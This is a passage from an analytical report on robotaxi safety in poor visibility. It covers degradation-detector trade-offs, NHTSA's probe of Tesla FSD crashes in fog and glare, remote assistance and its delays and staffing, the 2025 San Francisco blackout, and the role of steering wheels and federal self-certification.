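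One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different starting points and compare their outputs. They often disagree about images unlike those in the training data, and greater disagreement suggests greater uncertainty. This method needs more computing power, and it can fail because networks that learn from the same recordings can share the same gap and all wrongly classify a foggy road as empty.

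Engineers can also train software to judge its inputs. Park and colleagues trained a detector to learn how far to trust each part of a camera image. Their scores show how well it found cars, but not how often it would recognize a blocked lens or wrongly discount a clean one.

### Missed episodes and false alarms

The most important measures of a degradation detector are the share of bad episodes it detects and how often it raises a false alarm. No robotaxi company appears to publish both for its fleet, so the figures below are invented.

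Suppose a fleet meets 200 episodes of severe sensor degradation per million miles and detects 95% of them, missing 10. If it also raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles and stops each time, it makes 1,000 needless stops over the same distance. Only 190 of its 1,190 alarms, or 16%, are genuine. False alarms outnumber severe episodes because the episodes are so rare, even though the detector isn't especially bad.

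A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would make about 150 needless stops and miss an average of 1.5 severe episodes a day. Changing the threshold to reduce one number would raise the other.

| Threshold | Episodes detected | Episodes missed per million miles | Needless stops per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 2 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 80% | 40 | 100 |

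The best threshold depends on how dangerous a missed episode is compared with a needless stop. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one avoids 900 needless stops but adds 30 missed episodes, so it makes the fleet safer only if a missed episode is less than 30 times as dangerous as a needless stop. Moving to the sensitive threshold instead avoids 8 missed episodes but adds 9,000 needless stops, so it makes the fleet safer only if a missed episode is more than 1,125 times as dangerous.

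These ratios differ between roads. A needless stop on a quiet street mostly annoys people, but on a fast road it could cause a serious crash, so a company could use different thresholds for different roads. It could also reduce the harm from false alarms by responding gradually, for example by slowing from 45 to 35 mph on weak evidence of fog and stopping only on strong evidence.

Even one false alarm per 1,000 miles is a demanding target. At an average of 20 mph, a car takes 50 hours to drive that far, and a detector that checks ten images a second makes 1.8 million checks, of which only one can raise a false alarm. Engineers can make the target easier to meet by requiring several bad images in a row before the car responds, but this delays the response. Waiting for ten images takes a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 20 m.

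A late alarm may be little better than none. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), an alarm 2 seconds before it reaches an obstacle leaves it 40 m to stop. An automated system that starts braking after half a second needs 60 m on a wet road, so the car would still hit the obstacle at about 28 mph. With a driver who needs a second and a half to brake, it would hit the obstacle at about 40 mph.

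### Nine crashes in reduced visibility

Some of the best public evidence on how cars fail to detect degraded visibility on real roads comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD (Supervised). The agency opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3s, and one report alleged an injury, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints.com.

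NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla about the four crashes, listed sun glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions of concern. The agency thought drivers might not have realized that they were responsible for choosing suitable roads and weather. Someone who doesn't know this may leave the system on in fog and assume it will warn them if it can't operate safely.

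The letter defined reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Wipers can clear ordinary rain and headlights can deal with ordinary darkness, so the investigation isn't a general test of how the system drives at night or in rain.

The alleged defect was initially that the software failed to fully detect reduced visibility or respond to it appropriately. By March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed the allegation to the degradation detection system failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The main question had changed from how well the software drives in fog to whether it detects that it can no longer handle it.

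On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. It published its findings in two documents, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The document that closed the preliminary evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. The one that opened the engineering analysis covered 3,203,754, including newer model years. Both list nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

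Tesla developed the original detection system in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, although NHTSA gives only the dates.

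In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that had impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A network that assigns high confidence to a wrong result could produce that pattern. If glare or dust removed the vehicle ahead from the camera's image, the software might classify the road as empty and raise no alarm. NHTSA has not published enough detail to establish whether this happened, because it describes what the system failed to do but not the confidence scores the system calculated.

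Tesla told the agency that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. By Tesla's analysis, the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls this a failing grade. Even in the three crashes, the update might not have prevented a collision, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver responds in time.

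That grade is a little unfair, because nine crashes cannot show how often the detector works. NHTSA's list would not include a case where a car detected fog, warned its driver in time and avoided a crash, so calculating a detection rate would also require the number of successful warnings.

NHTSA believes that the list may also leave out some crashes, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all the relevant ones in a uniform way. The agency is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. It is also concerned about the updated detection system, although in March it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

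Outsiders may never learn much about some incidents. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), filed on 9 March, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its data on eight crash reports. It argued that competitors could benefit from data revealing how its software works and how it investigates incidents. These commercial reasons are understandable, but secrecy prevents independent researchers from checking how long before a crash a warning came.

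### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

Several of the 24 requests in NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 address these problems. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognize a visibility problem after the problem first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognize at all.

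NHTSA also asks about two pieces of software called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It wants to know how many images Tesla used to train and test each one, how many of those images showed fog, glare or dust, and what threshold each uses. These questions imply that both are classifiers. The Ranker may be the update that Tesla began in June 2024, but NHTSA doesn't connect the two in its letter.

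For both, NHTSA requested four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. From these, anyone could calculate the two rates that matter:

detection rate = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

false-alarm rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

The results would still depend on the test images. If Tesla tested mostly thick fog, which is easy to recognize, the detection rate would be higher than if it tested mostly thin haze with the sun behind it. The false-alarm rate would also be per image or per recording, so someone would have to convert it into alarms per mile.

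The agency also asked about changes since April 2023 that reduced unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, and whether these changes had led to more missed detections. This is the same trade-off as in the table above. Owners notice and complain when their cars brake for no reason, but they are much less likely to notice that a detector has missed a patch of haze unless they crash. A company that responds mainly to complaints could therefore end up with too strict a threshold.

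In 2024, Tesla also made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message, though there could be a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore frequent false alarms. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any research into its effect on safety.

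NHTSA also believes the internal document "Radar Saves Us" is relevant to design changes in the detection system, so it asked Tesla to explain the connection and provide supporting test records.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches things that cameras miss. That guess is plausible, but it is based on the document's title. The document might instead describe radar's value as a check on the cameras.

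Tesla would probably answer that the radar available in 2021 did more harm than good. In private messages that Electrek published, Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal once cameras were good enough. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available, which is a stronger objection to Tesla's current designs than to its 2021 decision.

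Even a noisy radar might help a car detect when its cameras can no longer see well. Engineers could stop using the radar to decide when to brake but still use it to count the moving vehicles the cameras miss. If the cameras suddenly missed most of the vehicles the radar detected, the car could slow down. Musk's argument about noise doesn't address this more limited use.

On 5 August, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, which were due on 12 August. NHTSA agreed the next day, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The new deadline of 23 September covered the questions about "Radar Saves Us", unnecessary braking, individual crashes and changes to the system. Tesla still had to answer the questions about the softened alert and the error counts for its two classifiers by 12 August.

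Neither Tesla's answers nor a recall for the alleged defect appeared to be public by early December 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in mid-October, describes the investigation as still under way. The investigation is an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

### What may carry over to Tesla's robotaxis

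The investigation covers only supervised driving, so it doesn't show that a Model Y robotaxi or a Cybercab has the alleged defect. There are still reasons to think some of the findings are relevant.

Tesla's private cars and robotaxis both rely on cameras alone, so the same glare or dust reduces the information available to each. When Tesla began unsupervised rides in Austin in January 2026, the cars used the same FSD software stack as private Teslas, according to Electrek (2026). Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a Turkish newspaper report on version 15 of FSD, adds that private cars and robotaxis share a new vision encoder. The encoder converts images into numbers that the rest of the software uses. If those numbers contain no information about a vehicle in the haze, the later parts of the software can't detect it from that image, whether or not the car has a driver.

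Even if Tesla's robotaxis and private cars share software, Tesla has good reason to give them different thresholds for detecting poor visibility. A false alarm may only put a message on the screen in a private car, but it could make a robotaxi stop needlessly. Tesla also decides when and where its robotaxis operate, so it can keep them off a foggy road that a private owner would choose to use.

Tesla could also point out that the evidence is old. The fatal crash happened three years ago, and all nine crashes came before version 15, which Tesla began releasing to private cars in November 2026. Sözcü reports that, according to Tesla, the new encoder improved the rate of safety-critical events requiring a driver to intervene 25-fold. Tesla hasn't explained how it calculated this. The figure is also an average across all conditions, and most driving takes place in good visibility, so the improvement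 in fog could be much larger or much smaller.

Nine crashes may also be few for 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA would need to know how far those vehicles drove with FSD on to judge that, and it has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Mileage in fog and glare would be even more useful, but Tesla would have trouble calculating it if its software often failed to recognize those conditions.

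Tesla's best defence in the investigation may be that the driver was responsible for watching the road. An attentive driver can see fog without an alert. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, acknowledged that the company's manuals require drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. But she was concerned that Tesla's features and public statements encouraged people to rely on the system too much. Version 15 may add to that concern, since Sözcü reports that it monitors drivers' attention less strictly in the profiles meant for faster driving.

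Tesla cannot use this defence for a robotaxi, because no one on board has a duty to watch the road. But unlike a supervised car, a robotaxi can brake as soon as it detects a problem, without waiting for a person to react. In the earlier example, this reduced the impact speed from 40 to 28 mph. The car would have had to detect the problem at least a second sooner to avoid the crash.

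## What happens when the car stops and remote staff step in

In the earlier example, a car runs into a fog bank at 40 mph before sunrise. If its software detects straight away that the sensors can no longer reach far enough, it has to choose between slowing down, pulling over and stopping in its lane. If the car then can't continue by itself, someone in another city may have to help it remotely.

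### Slowing, pulling over or stopping in the lane

Slowing down is the mildest response and often the right one. A car that can sense only 30 m ahead can still stop in time from about 30 mph, and if the fog thins after half a mile, the passenger may hardly notice. But the slower the car goes, the more likely someone is to hit it from behind. According to Electrek, an SUV ran into a Tesla robotaxi that was moving forward at 2 mph in a right-turn lane in Austin, and the safety monitor later reported pain. The SUV's driver was technically at fault, but drivers make that mistake more easily when a car is moving much more slowly than they expect.

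To pull over out of traffic, the car has to find the kerb or shoulder, check that nothing is parked there and no cyclist is coming up on that side, and look behind if it has to cross a lane. A stored map can show where the shoulder is, but not whether a lorry has just broken down on it.

Stopping in the lane requires the least sensing, since the car only has to brake without hitting whatever is in front. As fog thickens, the car is therefore likely to lose its better options first. It becomes unable to cross a lane safely, then unable to find a clear space at the kerb. It can then only stop in live traffic, where the fog hides it from drivers behind.

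On a wet road, a driver following at 40 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking needs 67 m to stop. If fog hides the stopped car until it is 40 m away, the driver hits it at about 33 mph. At 25 mph, the same driver needs only 32 m and stops about 8 m short of the car. Stopping in the same fog could therefore be reasonable on a back street but dangerous on a main road. Hazard lights reduce the risk because a lamp is visible through fog from farther away than a car's bodywork.

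The danger also grows the longer the car is stopped. If the lane carries 300 vehicles an hour, one comes up behind the stopped car every 12 seconds. A two-minute stop exposes the car to 10 drivers and a twenty-minute stop to 100. Once a few drivers have stopped safely behind it, the danger moves to the back of the queue.

The car can avoid some of this by pulling over early. Suppose it needs to detect traffic 60 m behind it to change lanes, and its range is falling from 100 m by 2 m every second. It then has 20 seconds to move over before it can no longer see far enough behind. Some of these stops will prove unnecessary because the fog clears, but the company has to accept them so that the car can still pull over when the fog gets worse.

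In early 2026, several companies described their stopping routines in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator investigating their use of remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that a lorry whose request for help went unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Asked by Markey about failed connections, Waymo and Zoox wrote that their cars can pull over without any connection to staff. When only the connection fails, the sensors still work and the car can look for a good place to stop. In fog, the car may have to do this with sensors whose range barely extends to the kerb.

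Zoox may provide better evidence on where cars stop. As a condition of its federal exemption, NHTSA requires Zoox to report cars that stop inappropriately on roads, according to Reuters.

Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that it tells riders whose car can't proceed to stay seated with their belts fastened, but that they may get out if they judge that to be safer. If the car has stopped in a live lane on a fast road in fog, neither choice is clearly better, because the car may be hit but a person on foot has no airbags or flashing lights.

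### Advice from a distance

If fog is the only problem, the stopped car may just need to wait for it to lift. If the car can't find a way to continue, it sends remote staff a request for help.

Waymo's letter to Markey describes how remote assistance works. The car sends a request to an available agent with the right certification. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and can reject it. Agents answer in seconds on average, and Waymo claims its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before the agent replies.

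A car at 25 mph travels about 110 m in ten seconds, so advice from remote staff that takes that long can't help it avoid a crash, and Waymo doesn't claim that it can. Waymo's agents help when a car can't determine how to proceed at a blocked street. The car has to do its own emergency braking.

A driverless car may fail to reject bad advice from remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A remote agent had given the car incorrect information. All seven companies that replied to Markey had assured him that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Software can fairly easily reject a suggested path that runs through a cyclist, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer when the car requested help because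 it couldn't determine the answer itself.

### Driving from a distance

When a remote person drives the car directly, any delay in the data link adds to the car's stopping distance. If the video takes 150 milliseconds to reach the driver and the command takes another 150 to get back, a car doing 45 mph travels an extra 6 m before it responds, on top of the distance it covers while the driver reacts. At 10 mph, the extra distance is 1.3 m.

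Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Among the companies that gave figures, they found average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. They note that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The company argues that physical distance matters much less than the route data takes through the network, but the senator's staff reply that Waymo's own figures undermine this. Both are partly right, because light in an optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 km between the Philippines and California, so distance could account for roughly half of the extra delay. When an agent takes several seconds to answer a question, another tenth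 of a second hardly matters. It would matter far more if the agents drove the cars, which Waymo says they never do.

Neither kind of help restores lost visibility, because the remote person depends on the car's own sensors. The picture they receive may even be worse than the original, since compressing video for a mobile network tends to smooth away small differences in brightness. Software working on the raw image in the car might have a better chance of finding a faint pedestrian than the remote person.

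Zoox's staff use a tool that shows them what the automated driving system detects, presumably including radar and lidar data. That could help them interpret the scene, but it doesn't add anything the car hasn't already measured.

Remote staff may still have other useful information, such as a forecast that the fog will lift in ten minutes or data from another car showing that it ends at the next junction. They can also talk to the passenger, who may be able to see that the road is clear even if mud has covered a camera. The passenger's description could help staff decide whether to wait or send someone out, but nobody should use it to steer the car.

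Fog restricts remote driving to very low speeds. If the link adds 300 milliseconds of delay and the remote driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car travelling at 10 mph needs about 10.5 m to stop on a wet road. The driver could move the car at that speed if they could reliably see 15 m ahead. If they could see only 8 m, they would have to go slower or leave the car where it was.

### What Waymo, Tesla and Zoox disclose

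The table sets out what the three robotaxi companies told Markey and his staff in early 2026.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 70 on duty at any time | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto | Several centres in the US |
| Delay in the link | Median 150 ms one way from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Not disclosed | 333 ms at worst |
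| Time to answer a request | "A matter of seconds" on average | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Powers | Advice; can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph in rare cases | Advice, small movements and, as a last resort, remote driving at up to 10 mph | Advice only |

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, since most requests resolve themselves. That is a fair reason not to treat every request as a failure, but without the number, nobody outside the company can judge whether 70 people are enough.

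Tesla's operators can take direct control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and other measures have failed. Tesla allows this so that staff can promptly move a car that is "in a compromising position" without waiting for someone to reach it. A car stranded in a foggy traffic lane would be one example. Operators can drive no faster than 10 mph, which also limits the harm from a crash, because a car at 10 mph has about a twentieth of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph.

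Waymo objects to remote driving but has built a tool for much the same emergency. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At that speed the car would take about 13 seconds to travel 12 m. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, and when it wrote to Markey in February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training. The tool suggests that Waymo, too, expects some cars to stop in unsafe places.

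### Tesla's remotely driven crashes

In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin stopped on the right-hand side of a street and would not move. The safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla recorded a minor injury.

In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal record, lists property damage and no injuries. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

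The public learned how these crashes happened only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash narratives. Two months later, Electrek (2026) reported a third crash under remote control, this one in Houston. Tesla listed the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in its report of that crash, but not in any of its other 21 crash reports.

Delay in the link probably doesn't explain the first two crashes by itself. At 9 mph, a 300-millisecond delay adds only about 1.2 m of travel, and fences and barricades don't move. It seems more likely that an operator misjudged the car's position on a screen or couldn't see the kerb properly. But Tesla has not disclosed its delays, so a much longer one is possible.

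We also can't judge how dangerous remote driving is from three crashes without knowing how many times operators have taken control. Three crashes would be alarming in 100 takeovers, but much less so in 100,000. They do show that operators can hit large, fixed objects at speeds below Tesla's 10 mph limit, which raises doubts about relying on remote driving in fog.

Both Austin cars had a monitor on board to ask for help. In a fully driverless car, the request has to come from the system or the rider.

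### How many people a fleet needs

A company can estimate its remote workload with simple arithmetic:

people kept busy = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60

If 1,000 cars each make one request an hour, and each request takes a minute to handle, the requests keep about 17 people busy. At ten requests an hour per car, that rises to about 167 people.

With exactly 17 people on duty in the first case, a company would soon have a queue, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, gives the chance of a wait if requests arrive at random and independently. On an ordinary day with 18 people on duty, about two-thirds of the cars would have to wait, for an average of 45 seconds. With 25 people, only about 4% would.

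Waymo's published figures imply a rough limit on how often its cars can request remote help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, which together drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour (Waymo, 2026). If every request took one minute, 70 agents could handle at most 4,200 an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles driven. Shorter requests would raise that limit. The true rate is presumably well below it, since agents need spare time between requests and some deal with collisions.

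Requests for help can't be assumed to be independent in bad weather. Cars that enter the same fog bank will probably ask for help within minutes of each other, whereas cars blocked by double-parked lorries on different streets ask at unrelated times. Each request may also take longer, because the agent can't see much either. If fog doubles both the number of requests and their length, the workload rises fourfold, and the staff needed rises from 17 people to 67.

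A sudden surge in requests is worse. Suppose fog makes 300 of the 1,000 cars stop and ask for help almost at once, and each needs three minutes of an agent's time. The 25 agents who coped easily on an ordinary day would need 36 minutes to clear those 900 minutes of work, even if they ignored every other request. If the last car in the queue were stopped in a lane with a vehicle approaching every 12 seconds, 180 vehicles would approach it before an agent helped.

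A large company can soften a surge in demand for remote staff by sharing them between cities, since fog in San Francisco is unlikely to coincide with fog in Atlanta. According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can call in more, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of available cars. Reducing the number of cars works well if the surge builds slowly, but it does little for cars that have already stopped.

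### The San Francisco blackout

The clearest real example of requests for remote help arriving together is the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, though it didn't involve poor visibility. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area, according to the company's January filing.

The cars could usually cross junctions by themselves where the traffic lights were out, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. They caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down, although Waymo doesn't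 mention darkness as a cause. Cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, totaling at least 53 hours. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest by hand. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. When SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes the episode as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, it is counting stops, which average about two for each of 829 cars.

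SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos also directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that at a hearing in March 2026, a city supervisor showed video of "fire trucks, and Muni buses stuck behind helpless Waymos".

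Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The timeline supports him. Traffic signals began to go dark around noon, and at 3 p.m. Waymo started calling some cars back because its own depots had lost power. Nearly 830 of its cars still passed through the area that day, and Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service once the queue had formed. But engineers had designed the cars to wait for an answer, so the software was part of the problem even if it worked as intended.

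According to a post from Stanford CIS, some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. An agent who handles one car's request and then takes the next from a general pool may never notice that the second car is stuck behind the first.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, of George Mason University, thinks the outage shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff. A staffing rule would be hard to write without knowing how many requests the cars make. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to give even the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets. Waymo released its count of stops three weeks later, but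 in March it still would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet.

Waymo now alerts staff when its cars' requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that the cars ask for fewer confirmations. A similar alert would be easy to add for fog. Marking a region as blacked out works because the cars could already cross junctions with dark signals safely, so most of their requests were unnecessary. Marking a region as foggy might make the cars slow down sooner, but it wouldn't help them detect a pedestrian.

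Tesla used the blackout to promote its service. In a 30 January filing to the commission, Tesla (2026) reported that the outage affected none of its cars in California and that all their rides that day finished without interruption. It credited its training of FSD (Supervised) but acknowledged that every car had a driver who could override the system. In reply comments two weeks later, Tesla (2026) argued that Waymo's stoppages raised questions about reliability and stressed that all of Tesla's remote operators work in the United States.

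The comparison isn't worth much because each Tesla had a person in the driver's seat who could look at a dark junction and decide whether to go. Hundreds of Waymos were sending requests for that decision to a small group of remote staff. Tesla's filing doesn't include how many times its drivers took over. A fair test would need Tesla's driverless cars in a similar blackout.

### Blocking emergency crews

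On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal regulator NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases. He told the companies to focus their resources on the problem at once, called them to meetings by the end of the month, and warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against those that didn't deal with significant safety concerns.

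The letter doesn't name any companies or give the number of incidents, so it doesn't show whether the rate per mile was rising or larger fleets were just having more encounters. It also combines two different faults. A car that drives into smoke has failed to detect or respond to a hazard, as in the Zoox recall, while one that blocks a fire engine may have detected everything correctly but stopped in a bad place.

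J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't deal well with that second fault, because it concerns only the risk of a crash. A Waymo stopped at a dark junction with its hazard lights on might be unlikely to be in a crash but still hold up an ambulance for 40 minutes. A company needs to consider both risks when deciding where its cars should stop in fog, because crashes then bring out more ambulances and drivers have less room to see and avoid a stopped car.

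If remote staff can't get a car moving, someone has to go and collect it. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that its car stays in its minimal risk condition while the company sends field staff. During the blackout, people had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of the cars themselves. City officials complained that Waymo was slow to respond to emergency services, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo agreed with them that the city's crews shouldn't have to move its cars. Until Waymo's staff arrive, though, a firefighter can get in and drive a car that is in the way, which wouldn't be possible if it had no steering wheel.

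## What the steering wheel and pedals still do, and what the law requires before they go

Manual controls are still useful in a fleet that normally runs without drivers. Engineers can test the cars with a safety driver, and staff, police or firefighters can drive a stranded car out of the way. If driverless operation has to stop for a few months, the company can put employees in the front seats and run a supervised service. Zoox's vehicle and Tesla's Cybercab don't have these controls, so the companies must find other ways to do these things or go without them.

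### What a fleet can do with a steering wheel

A company eventually has to test its driving software on a car in real fog. A safety driver with a steering wheel and brake pedal makes this much less dangerous, because the driver can often correct a mistake before it causes a crash. An employee in a car without manual controls might have a stop button, but couldn't steer to avoid a crash.

Tesla's solution is to build some Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals. According to the company's guide for first responders, quoted in Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), "a number of Cybercabs" have these controls for testing. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that Tesla uses them, with test drivers, in states where it has no permit for driverless cars. AutoGuide produced its article with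 the help of AI, so Tesla's guide is the better evidence, but federal crash records are also consistent with the use of such cars. Tesla filed four Cybercab crashes from September 2026 as driver-assistance crashes, and a test driver was present in all four, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. One of the four happened in Austin, so these cars aren't confined to states where Tesla lacks a permit. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many it has.

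A Cybercab with a steering wheel presumably has its cameras in the same places as one without, so what Tesla learns about glare or fog in one should apply to the other. Zoox has tested its software in modified Toyota SUVs with safety drivers, so its engineers have to allow for differences in size and braking between the SUVs and the robotaxi.

Manual controls also make it quicker to clear stranded cars. During the San Francisco blackout, people had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times. If ten employees each took ten minutes to reach a car and drive it away, they could make 63 retrievals in about an hour. If the cars had no steering wheels and ten recovery trucks each took half an hour per car, the job would take more than three hours.

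A company can replace some of this ability. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph, and NHTSA has asked the company whether people inside a Cybercab can move it with the touchscreen, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026). Both methods need a working computer. Most steering wheels are mechanically linked to the front wheels, so one person can steer while others push, even if the electronics fail.

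Steering wheels and pedals also help police and firefighters, though the benefit may be limited. In the blackout, first responders moved at least two Waymos themselves, so Waymo's own staff probably moved most of the cars. A firefighter also has to take the car out of automated mode and be confident that it won't drive off. Training can cover that, as well as how to open the doors or reach remote staff, but it can't replace the controls. Austin's emergency crews have trained to handle Cybercabs, FOX 7 Austin reported, and NHTSA (2026) lists an emergency response guide, a rescue sheet and training for responders among the documents in Zoox's exemption file.

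Steering wheels and pedals let a company return to supervised service, which is mainly useful during a long suspension. If Texas ordered Tesla to stop driverless operation, the company could put drivers in its Model Ys, as it does in California. It couldn't do that with its ordinary Cybercabs, which made up 60% of its registered robotaxis in Texas in late November. On a single foggy morning, having the controls would make little difference, because no company could find several hundred spare drivers in half an hour.

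### When a passenger takes hold of the wheel

Despite these benefits, a steering wheel also creates a risk, because a passenger could grab it while the car is moving. At 45 mph, a car turned 5 degrees off course would move sideways at about 1.75 m a second. A car 2 m wide, centred in a lane 3.5 m wide, has 0.75 m to spare on each side, so it would start to leave its lane in less than half a second. A frightened passenger in fog might grab the wheel with good intentions, and a drunk one might try to drive home.

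Robotaxi companies don't appear to publish how often passengers interfere with the controls, so outsiders can't properly judge the danger. Interference would have to be fairly common to justify removing the wheel on safety grounds alone, because there are other ways to prevent it. Some cars, including Tesla's Cybertruck, have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so their software could ignore the steering wheel during a driverless trip. A company could also fold the wheel away and lock it, or give its staff a controller that plugs into a socket. Each of these options would remain mostly as useful as an ordinary wheel in an emergency, although the controller would again depend on working electronics.

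The stronger reasons for removing the wheel are commercial. Removing it lowers the car's cost and frees cabin space, but doesn't make the car safer in fog.

### Self-certification and exemptions

An American carmaker can sell a new model without the government's prior approval if it certifies that the vehicle meets every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. It may not certify a vehicle if it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading, and NHTSA can check the vehicle afterwards. Most other countries require clearance before launch, according to IBTimes Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*.

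Most of these standards were written for cars with drivers. Standard 135, on brakes, requires a foot control for the service brakes, the ones a driver uses to slow down. Standard 108, on lamps, refers to turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back.

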